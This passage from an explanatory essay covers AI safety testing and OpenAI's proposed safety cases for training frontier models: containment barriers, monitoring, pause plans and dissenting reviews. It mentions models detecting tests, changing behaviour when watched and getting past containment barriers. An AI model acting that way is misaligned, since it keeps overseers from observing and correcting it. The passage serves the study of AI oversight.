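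Safer tests can be less informative. Testers can't observe how a model would use an internet connection if they don't give it one, and the model may detect that it is being tested. They could make the conditions more realistic, but a mistake would then be more likely to affect people outside the test. Yudkowsky argues that better engineering cannot completely remove this problem, because a test's safety is part of what makes it different from the dangerous situation.

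Developers could find out how serious this trade-off is by comparing each model's behaviour in isolated tests with its behaviour after release. Close agreement would suggest that they lose little information by isolating the model. They could also count how often their strongest models get past the barriers. If each new generation kept finding gaps after engineers had repaired the old ones, containment would not be keeping up with capability.

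### What OpenAI wants shown before training continues

Companies in other dangerous industries often have to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training as well. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.

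OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main requirements:

| Subject | What developers should do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check data and scoring, repair faulty tasks, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test | Inspection and measurement |
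| Containment | Put several barriers around the model and keep trying to break them | Simulated attacks |
| Monitoring | Catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause training if an urgent alert goes unanswered | Measured detection rates |
| Serious incidents | Change parts of the training, or sample the model's behaviour again, to find the cause | Controlled experiments |

This evidence is almost entirely empirical. Developers can meet these requirements without deriving a model's behaviour from its parts, the way an aircraft engineer can calculate the load on a wing. The experiments after an incident come closest to this, because they can show which part of training produced a behaviour. Rahimi and Recht asked for this kind of work in 2017. The monitoring requirement covers known kinds of misbehaviour, so it gives less protection against new ones.

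OpenAI also wants people to challenge the evidence. A member of another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Developers must have a plan to pause all affected training if they discover a problem that could invalidate the case. Such a plan helps only if somebody recognises the problem, which nobody did at Oppau. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether OpenAI's proposals would be enough, but thinks fully carrying them out would greatly improve on current practice.

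By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The following month Altman and Brockman proposed requiring companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each capability limit. For the first limit, they want the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor models. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable, so companies may find it harder to produce this evidence at each new limit.
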